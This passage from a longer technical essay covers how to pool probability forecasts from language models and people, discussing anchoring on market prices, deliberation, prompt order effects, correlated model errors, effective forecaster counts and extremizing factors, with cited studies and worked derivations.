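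Those models are long out of date, and 31 questions is a small sample. But later work also finds that models stay close to a crowd forecast when given one. The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) includes market data in the prompt, and most models' forecasts are near the market's. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely than Llama 4 Scout, which avoided very high probabilities even when the market's probability was close to 100%. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) covers markets on whether a company will mention a given word in an earnings call. It reports a gain from mixing the model's forecast with the market price, even though the model had already been given that price.

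### Cassi's crowd adjustment

Cassi built a step like this into its ForecastBench system. On questions from prediction platforms, the system produces its own forecast and then compares it with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. Bastani and colleagues report that the version with this step beat the version without it by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half of the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters at the time.

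Seeing the market price can improve a single forecast. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the price is the most useful single input for ForecastBench's market questions. But if the pool already contains the price, a forecast that has moved towards it adds less.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. The best mix of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. A forecaster that is worse than the market can therefore still improve a combined forecast if its forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't reflect.

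Now suppose that a system's original forecast is 60%, the market says 30%, and a review moves the system to 40%. The revised forecast already gives the market two-thirds of the weight. If we then combine it with the market, again giving the market two-thirds of the weight, the result is 33%, and the system's original forecast has a weight of one-ninth instead of one-third. Combining the original forecast with the market would have given 40%.

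The review could still help the pool if it catches real mistakes. A large gap between a forecast and the market may mean that the model misread the deadline, and correcting that error is better than averaging it in. We can't tell how much of the gain of nearly 0.01 came from catching mistakes and how much from using the market's information. To separate the two, we could combine the market price with the original forecasts, then with the adjusted ones, and compare the scores.

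### Deliberation between models

Models can also exchange reasons, as the students in Pennsylvania did. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Groups of three models made independent forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of the same model. The models in a group received either the same background facts or different ones. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median, so a gain could not come merely from individual forecasts moving towards the middle. They used log loss, which is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

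| Group | Background facts | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 0.02, meaning they gave the true outcome about 2% more probability, such as 61.2% instead of 60%. Groups of copies got slightly worse, though not significantly. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would raise the p-value of the only significant result to about 0.07, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. The study also doesn't show whether models gain from exchanging facts, because the background facts did not significantly improve even their independent forecasts.

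A later study found the same difference between mixed groups and copies. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room, where they exchanged very short messages until they agreed. Before each round of the 2026 football World Cup, the models forecast group winners and knockout matches. The average of the groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the independent forecasts on 31 of 44 events. The groups' average was also statistically indistinguishable from the price on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, although the models had no search tools and their training data ended before the tournament draw.

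The researchers tested copies on two other tasks, counting disks in a jar and reviewing scientific papers, and found no gain from discussion. On the disk task, showing the models each other's numbers without discussion helped, but less than discussion did.

Discussion did not make the group better than its best member. Google's model alone beat the mixed group on the disks and the World Cup, and Anthropic's model alone beat it on the papers. Nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust on which task, so this is a strong objection to deliberation only if we have reliable records of how each model has done on similar questions.

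After a discussion, the participants should usually count as one forecaster. In another task, the same models rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was, discussed it, and then rated it again privately. In 417 of 447 cases, the private rating was exactly what the group had agreed. Pooling all three ratings would count one opinion three times.

### Letting a model combine the forecasts

A language model can also aggregate forecasts by reading them and the reasoning behind them, then producing a final number. Alur and colleagues tried three versions of this on ForecastBench questions, each using ten independent forecasts.

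| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Model reads all ten and gives its own number | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Model searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

Just reading the forecasts gave a worse result than averaging them. The model's written reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers, possibly because unusual forecasts often come with striking arguments.

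In the version that beat the mean, a supervisor model lists the points on which the ten forecasters disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs searches to settle them. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast if that confidence is high and otherwise keeps the mean, then applies a calibration step.

The supervisor beats the mean by only 0.0015, so I would start with the mean and add a supervisor only if it scores better on resolved questions. The supervisor also does new research, which makes it partly an eleventh forecaster with a later information date, and some of its advantage may come from that research.

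### The order of forecasts in a prompt

A model that reads ten forecasts reads them in some order, so arrival order can matter again within the prompt. How much it matters depends on the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions through positions A to D. The accuracy of one very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by up to 57 percentage points. The accuracy of the far larger GPT-5.2 varied by 2 to 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, but by 21 points in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

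Conflicting evidence is closer to what an aggregator faces. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that two smaller models relied most on whichever item came first. With four to six items, the first had between 27% and 59% of the total influence, even after the researchers shuffled the evidence. Shuffling once only changes which item gets the extra influence. The favoured position also varies between models. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies models as graders, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option too often, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often.

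The remedy is to run the same prompt with the forecasts in several different orders and average the answers. Rotating the list is the usual way to choose the orders. Four forecasts would appear as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each occupies every position once. But A still comes before B in three of the four orders, which matters if A affects how the model reads B. In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) recommend a set that keeps each forecast in every position once and also includes the reverse of every order, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB.

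The test used multiple-choice questions with six options. For Qwen3.8-27B, averaging over six random orders left 17% of the variance that order causes. Six rotations left 14%, and six orders of the recommended kind left 5%. The recommended set requires no more orders than rotation when the number of items is even, but twice as many when it is odd.

Using more than one order matters more than which orders we choose, because even random shuffling removes most of the effect of order. Each order takes one pass of the model. If the supervisor searches for evidence, it makes sense to run the search once, save the results and repeat only the final reading. Otherwise each pass may find different evidence, and we can't tell its effect from the effect of order.

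None of these experiments used forecasts, but it is simple to check an aggregator for order effects. We run it several times with the forecasts in the same order, then several times with them shuffled. If the answers vary more when the forecasts are shuffled, order matters. Averaging over orders won't stop a model from giving outliers too much weight, though, because it does that in every order. The plain mean avoids both problems and is easy to compute.

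### Collecting forecasts blind

The simplest protection against copying is to collect each forecaster's first answer before showing them anyone else's. Metaculus, for example, hides forecasts in its bot tournaments. For an AI forecaster with a search tool, this means leaving the aggregate out of the prompt and blocking forecasting platforms and prediction markets from its search results.

Forecasts made without seeing others can still be good. Alur and colleagues removed market prices and blocked the main prediction-market sites for a week of live forecasts in August 2025. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, their system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, a difference too small to show that either was better. A system can still copy some forecasts under these conditions, because news articles quote betting odds and training data contains published forecasts.

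It helps to save the prompt and search results each forecaster saw, along with any market price or aggregate forecast and its date. If forecasters later see the crowd's forecast or discuss the question, their new answers should go in a separate column instead of replacing the first ones. The market price can then be included in the pool as a separate forecast.

Suppose the market price implies a 30% chance of a milestone, and five AI systems that haven't seen the price all forecast 50%. If past results suggest giving the market two-thirds of the weight, the aggregate is 37%. If the systems had seen the price first and moved to 35%, the same rule would give 32%. An analyst can use the blind forecasts to try any weight for the market and compare the results, but would have to run all five systems again if only the revised forecasts were available.

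## How far machine forecasters share their errors

Forecasters who can't see each other's answers can't copy them, but they can still make the same mistakes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), language models giving trading signals agreed even though they answered separately. Agreement is a problem when the models are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

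How much a pool gains from extra forecasters depends on the correlation between their errors.

### The effective number of forecasters

Take *n* forecasters whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and suppose that every pair of errors has correlation *r*. To get the variance of the mean error, we add up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², then divide by *n*²:

variance of the mean = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

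The mean error of *m* independent forecasters has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as steady as that of the correlated pool:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| Forecasters | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Limit (1/*r*) | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

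Averaging forecasts reduces the part of the error that differs between forecasters but leaves the part they share. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging ten forecasters is only as useful as averaging about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more forecasters can never raise that figure above 1.25.

The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all the forecasters are ten points too high on average, the correlation doesn't reflect it, and the pool will also be ten points too high.

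*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. Five of them counted as 1.96. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same task was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

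### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly the forecasting errors of different models correlate. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each of 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The models had no search tool, and Spiro prompted them to reply with only a single number.

Spiro subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast and correlated the resulting signed errors. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for a mean of 0.77. Some questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78.

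Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of such models.

Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Between the start of that month and the following February, Metaculus's community forecasts moved slightly towards the figures the three models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20. But people's forecasts also tend to approach the truth as news arrives. After Spiro accounted for that, the remaining movement was about 2% of the gap between the community and the models, and was not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and it can't rule out an effect of 7%.

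Another test compared the average errors of people and models by topic. Before ChatGPT, both tended to overestimate the chance of events most in the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing, but with only five topics, the change in correlation could easily be due to chance.

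### Errors that share an outcome

Signed errors correlate even when forecasters have nothing in common, because any two forecasters' errors tend to have the same sign. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% has a negative error, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% has a positive one. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that the three companies built nearly the same forecaster.

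A calculation that is not in Spiro's paper shows how large this effect can be. It assumes that two calibrated forecasters have the same Brier score, *B*, on a set of questions of which a share *q* resolve Yes, and that their evidence is independent given the outcome.

1. When a calibrated forecaster says *p*, the event happens with probability *p*. The expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). *B* is therefore the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all questions.
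2. With probability *p*, the event happens and the forecast is too low by 1 − *p*. The expected shortfall is again *p*(1 − *p*), or *B* on average. All of it comes from the questions that resolve Yes, so the mean error on those is −*B*/*q*. By the same reasoning, the mean error on the others is *B*/(1 − *q*).
3. Once we fix the outcome, the two errors are independent, so only these means contribute to the covariance. It equals *q*(*B*/*q*)² + (1 − *q*)(*B*/(1 − *q*))², or *B*²/[*q*(1 − *q*)].
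4. Calibrated forecasters have a mean error of zero overall, so the variance of each one's error is *B*. Dividing the covariance by *B* gives the correlation:

*r* = *B* / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

The denominator is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.25 when half the events happen. If *B* is 0.15, the correlation is then 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, even though the forecasters share no evidence.

Spiro's three models had Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18, with a mean of 0.175. Calibrated forecasters with that mean score and independent evidence would have errors that correlate at 0.70 if half the questions resolved Yes, and more strongly otherwise. The observed correlation was not much higher, at 0.77. We can't conclude that the models had independent evidence, because they were not calibrated, and the forecasts of all three were too high by 7 to 14 points on average. But the 0.77 doesn't show that they were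 effectively one forecaster either. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on people, not with the correlation between individual people on these 568 questions.

The results by topic have the same problem. Before ChatGPT, both people's and models' forecasts on technology were about 25 points too high, but the figure for people is based on 16 questions. If unusually few of those events happened, everyone's forecasts would look too high. Spiro lists one average error per topic for the models, and about three quarters of the questions in this test resolved before ChatGPT. If the models' averages cover both periods, they share more outcomes with the earlier human figures than with the later ones. That could explain part of the drop from 0.87 to −0.28.

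The effective number correctly describes what averaging achieves, whatever causes the correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the average of a very large pool would be 70% for every event that happens and 30% for every event that doesn't. Its Brier score would be 0.09, the same as 1.67 independent forecasters would achieve. But anyone who noticed the pattern could answer every question correctly, so the limit of 1/*r* applies to the plain average, not to the information in the pool. Extremizing, which pushes the average away from 50%, can recover some of that information when forecasters have independent evidence, but can make the pool overconfident when they share evidence.

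To tell these cases apart, we can convert the forecasts to log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, and calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved Yes and those that resolved No. The average of the two correlations measures shared evidence better than the correlation of signed errors does. In the example above, this average would be zero. We can then put it into the effective-number formula to estimate how many independent bodies of evidence the pool contains.

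This measure also counts evidence that forecasters share and use correctly, such as the knowledge that most bills never become law. A pool should count that knowledge only once, so the correlation should include it. The measure needs a limit on extreme forecasts, for the same reason the log-odds mean does. It also needs a fair number of questions with each outcome. With 50 questions, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14.

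### Stronger models agree more

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any link between them.

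Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. This may be because strong models miss only the hardest questions, where they may all choose the same plausible wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that difficulty explains little of the trend. They measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy implies:

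similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Adjusting for accuracy matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions.

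Both papers use exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Across 15 models on a mix of standard tests, the mean error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

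Chen also found that an average correlation can hide joint failures. All 67 models in a larger pool failed on 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. This finding rests on only 17 problems. Still, it suggests that a pool of forecasters with an effective number of 2 may not have two separate chances to foresee each surprise, because forecasters who differ on routine questions may all miss the same rare event.

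### Choosing five forecasts

If models share so much of their error, adding a less accurate model that makes different mistakes can improve a combined forecast more than adding another run of the best one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for bots. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. The researchers gathered the research in advance and included it in the prompts.

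Aitchison and colleagues then scored all 101 ways of dividing five places among the models, with at most three places for any one model. They averaged three runs of each model, so the places worked as weights. The best combination gave two places to the specially trained model, one each to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none to Kimi K2.5.

Each member's importance was measured by removing it and finding the best team without it. On the scoring scale, a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0 and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

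| Model removed | Points lost by the best remaining team |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, so they could replace one another better than any model in the pool could replace Grok 4.

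The gain of 1.7 points was small, equivalent to giving the true outcome about 1.2% more probability. The researchers also chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, but with so few questions even the ranking might change in another tournament.

### Spread is not the same as independence

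Aitchison and colleagues explain their result with the identity that Lorenz and colleagues used for the students in Zurich: the squared error of the mean forecast is the average squared error minus the spread. It is tempting to read this as advice to add forecasters who disagree. But a change in the spread usually changes the average error too. Suppose an event happens, and two forecasters had given it the following probabilities:

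| Forecasts | Average error | Spread | Pool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.130 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 40% and 70% | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.203 |
| 70% and 90% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Each of the last three pools has more spread than the first. One is equally accurate, one is much worse and one is better.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against treating the identity as causal. Its three terms can't vary independently, so it cannot show that making a crowd more diverse will make it more accurate. Douven cites forecasting data in which greater spread among forecasts went with larger errors, and defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, which researchers can measure separately. The evidence for Grok 4's value is therefore the drop in the team's score when it was removed, since the distance between its forecasts and the others'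 would not have been enough to show it.

### Repeated runs

Forecasters in a pool can share errors because they use the same model, similar training data, the same search results or the same prompt. Repeated runs of one AI forecaster usually share all of these.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers by repeatedly running 15 open models on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They measured errors in powers of ten. On any one question, runs of the same model behaved like independent draws around that model's typical answer. But the typical answer was often far off, and averaging the runs can't correct that. Across questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two runs of the same model and 0.59 for two different models.

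We can use these two correlations to compare pools, assuming that all the models are equally accurate:

| Pool | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 30 runs | 1.10 |
| 5 models, 1 run each | 1.49 |
| 5 models, 6 runs each | 1.52 |
| 30 models, 1 run each | 1.65 |

One run from each of five models is more useful than thirty runs of one model, and running each of the five six times instead of once adds almost nothing. In the experiment, averaging thirty runs of one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

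Making the answers more random did not help much either. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, from 0.4 to 1.0. The spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of their average changed by at most about 1%.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging repeated runs of each model separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than repeated runs of the most accurate model. When models differ a lot in accuracy, adding a worse one can increase error more than its independence reduces it.

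These models had at most 72 billion parameters, no search tool and little room to reason. A forecasting system that does new searches on every run may vary more, so its owner should measure the correlation between runs instead of assuming it is 0.91.

### Training, search results and prompts

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and companies then train them in similar ways to give answers that people like. Spiro suggests that both of these, along with similar architectures, cause shared error, but did not test them separately. Search results can't be the cause in that study because the models had none.

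The estimation study provides some evidence that different models share errors beyond the effect of a shared true answer. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which makes their errors correlate in much the same way as a shared outcome does. Removing this pattern lowered the correlation between the models' average errors only from 0.83 to 0.69. Wrong official answers can also make errors correlate, just as a wrongly resolved forecasting question would make every good forecaster appear to fail at once. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed questions whose official answers looked wrong, but this made little difference.

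Models can also make the same errors because they share search results. If a search misses a crucial article, every model that relies on the results will lack that information. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results and asked them how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. A majority vote was right on 82.9% of the questions, barely more than the best single model's 82.4%.

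Kota counted each answer as right or wrong, so a shared outcome adds little to these correlations if the models err about equally often on Yes and No questions. But the models were working out what had already happened rather than forecasting. Kota also had no comparison group in which each model ran its own search, so we can't tell how much of the correlation came from the shared search results.

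Prompts matter as well. In the estimation study, some models used one version of the prompt in some runs and another in others. Answers from the same run shared an extra error, which accounted for up to 11% of the variance in some models. Giving each member of a mixed team its own way of breaking down the problem reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Kohli tried three prompts, and the nine models still counted as only 2.0 to 2.5 judges. The result therefore did not depend on one wording, but it leaves open what would happen if each model got a different prompt.

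We can find out which causes matter in a particular pool by changing one thing at a time on the same questions. For example, we might run two models with one saved set of search results, then let each do its own search. Suppose the correlation of their log-odds among questions with the same outcome falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The limit on the effective number then rises from 1.25 to 2, and separate searches are probably worth paying for, provided that each model's own forecasts remain as accurate. If the correlation stays at 0.8, the money would be better spent on a forecaster with different training.

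## Pushing the pooled probability toward 0 or 1

Forecasters with separate evidence are worth adding only if the pooling rule combines that evidence, and averages mostly don't. An average can't be closer to 0 or 1 than the most extreme forecast in the pool. If three forecasters each move from 50% to 60% on independent evidence, their combined evidence supports 77%, but any average of their forecasts is 60%.

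The usual remedy is extremizing, which multiplies the log-odds of the aggregate by a factor *a* above 1:

extremized log-odds = *a* × log-odds of the aggregate

In this example the right factor is 3. A factor of 2 would move 60% to 69% and 90% to 98.8%, and leave 50% unchanged. Extremizing helped more than the other adjustments Ungar and colleagues tried in the Good Judgment Project.

### Why averages are too cautious

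The first reason given in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) is that probabilities are bounded at 0 and 1, so individual errors pull the mean forecast toward the middle. Suppose the evidence justifies 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster overstates the odds by a factor of 4.5 and says 97.6%. Another understates them by the same factor and says 66.7%. Their mean is 82%, because a forecast can be at most ten points too high but up to ninety points too low. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 90%. The median of a large group also avoids the problem if as many people err upwards as downwards.

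Their other reason applies to the median and the log-odds mean too. A careful forecaster who knows she has seen only part of the evidence stays closer to 50% than she would if she had seen all of it, which makes her better calibrated. But the group has more evidence than she has, so its forecast should be more confident than hers. So a weighted mean can need correcting even when every forecast in it is calibrated, a 2010 result that Peng and colleagues cite.

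*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip land heads. Each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled probability should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to choose the right factor without knowing what the forecasters saw.

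### Factors fitted on people

Baron and colleagues used 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project to look for the best factor. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise on that question.

| Group | Aggregate | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
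| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The mean needed a larger factor than the median, as expected if both problems affect the mean and only one affects the median. The experts' forecasts needed less extremizing, presumably because each expert already had more of the evidence. After extremizing, the less expert group was more accurate than the experts.

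These factors are less certain than they look. The researchers left out one question at a time, refitted the factor, and reported the standard deviation of the results, which was 0.03 to 0.09. Any two of those fits share nearly all their data, so they are bound to agree closely. The standard correction multiplies the figures by about nine, giving standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers also computed the "after" scores on the same questions they used to fit the factors.

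*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) builds the correction into a statistical model. In this model, each expert's log-odds are the log-odds that the full evidence would justify, shrunk towards zero, plus random error. The aggregate is the mean of the experts' log-odds multiplied by a single factor that undoes the shrinking. On 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 experts, this method beat several widely used ones. It has little room to overfit because only the factor has to be fitted, but the fitted value is still specific to those experts and questions.

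### Which way is extreme?

Multiplying a forecast's log-odds by a factor above 1 pushes it away from 50%, which makes sense if the forecasters would have said 50% without any evidence. On many questions, they would have started from a different probability. Suppose that milestones of some kind are reached 5% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence both move from 5% to 15%. Doubling the log-odds of 15% gives 3%, which is below their starting point even though both found favourable evidence. Bayes' rule instead doubles the shift from 5% to 15% on the log-odds scale, which gives 37%.

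In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024) write the general rule as a push away from a reference value, such as the probability the forecasters would share before seeing their own evidence. If the factor is below 1, the rule pulls the aggregate towards the reference value. Baron and colleagues also found that some data needed factors below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were much too extreme.

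For a new kind of AI milestone, forecasters may disagree about the reference value as much as about the answer. Extremizing a pooled forecast of 15% would raise it if the reference value is 5% but lower it if the reference value is 50%. When it is unclear which value is right, it is safer not to extremize.

### Deriving the factor from the overlap

When the starting point is 50%, we can work out how the factor depends on shared evidence. Suppose each forecaster sees a signal *x* that averages +*m* if the event will happen and −*m* if it won't. Each signal has normally distributed noise with variance σ², and the noise of any two forecasters has correlation *r*.

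1. For one signal, the log of the likelihood ratio is [(*x* + *m*)² − (*x* − *m*)²] / 2σ², which simplifies to 2*mx*/σ². The prior log-odds are zero, so this is also the forecaster's log-odds.
2. Since the signals are equally good and equally correlated, someone who saw all *n* of them would need only their mean. The noise in that mean has variance σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.
3. Putting the mean signal and its smaller variance into the formula from step 1 gives the log-odds that the whole pool justifies:

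pooled log-odds = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] × mean log-odds

The multiplier is the same expression as the effective number of forecasters. For ten forecasters with a log-odds mean of 70%, it gives:

| *r* | Multiplier | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Here *r* is the correlation of log-odds among questions with the same outcome. Using the 0.77 that Spiro found for signed errors would probably make the multiplier too small.

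An extremizing factor fitted on people is too large for near-copies of one model. Suppose ten AI forecasters have an *r* of 0.8 and a log-odds mean of 70%. The less expert group's median factor of 2.34 would move the pool to 88%, when the evidence supports only 74%. On such questions the mistake adds 0.02 to the expected Brier score, slightly more than the superforecasters' lead over AI systems in early 2026. Extremizing too little can increase the score more. If *r* is 0.2, leaving the pool at 70% instead of moving it to 95% adds 0.064.

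The derivation assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, and it needs an estimate of *r* for the pool. If a few pairs of forecasters are much more alike than the rest, a single *r* is only an approximation.

### Reading the overlap from the spread

The 2016 partial-information model is a more general version of this idea. It treats the evidence as a large collection of small pieces, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share *δ* of the evidence, and any two forecasters have a proportion *λ* of their evidence in common. The factor, which applies to a scale similar to log-odds called the probit scale, is

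*g* × √(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *gδ*), where *g* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*λ*]

If ten forecasters each see a tenth of the evidence and share half of what they see, the factor is 1.9. If they share 80% of it, the factor is 1.2. A pooled forecast of 70% would move to 84% in the first case and 74% in the second. Both results are close to those of the simpler formula.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar estimate *δ* and *λ* from the forecasts on a single question, without past results. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed forecasters, and forecasts close together suggest shared evidence. They tested the method on 123 events with forecasts from 44 superforecasters. Their aggregate had a better Brier score than the log-odds mean, the probit mean and the plain mean, which did worst.

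They also point out that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, because team members know a lot and share what they know. Alur and colleagues report that the best factor was 1.72 for the ForecastBench superforecasters, who worked largely alone. The same experts can therefore need different factors depending on whether they talk to each other.

Using the spread is risky with AI forecasts because repeated runs can differ by chance. If a method treats spread as a sign of separate evidence, raising the models' temperature would make it extremize the pool more, even though a higher temperature adds no information. Averaging each forecaster's runs first removes most of this randomness.

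*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) tries to separate randomness from real differences in knowledge. It analyzes four years of Good Judgment Project forecasts with a model that splits a forecaster's inaccuracy into three parts: bias (a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low), noise (the influence of irrelevant signals), and a lack of relevant information. It then compares each aggregate with the individual forecasters on all three.

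Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian aggregators, which aim to infer the information behind each forecast, also reduced bias and drew more information from the crowd. Forty runs of one AI forecaster that all use the same search results contain little more information than a single run, so averaging them already provides most of the benefit of pooling. When several AI systems have searched different sources, a plain average leaves some of their evidence unused.

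### The square root of three

As with a half-life, the factor that fits past questions best may not help with the next set. Metaculus's community forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor chosen to fit the early years would have been too large for the later ones.

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden offered a way to choose the factor without past data. They imagine an adversary who knows the pooling rule and chooses what each forecaster sees to make the rule do as badly as possible. The main restriction is roughly that each additional forecaster must add less new information than the one before. The best factor against this adversary approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows.

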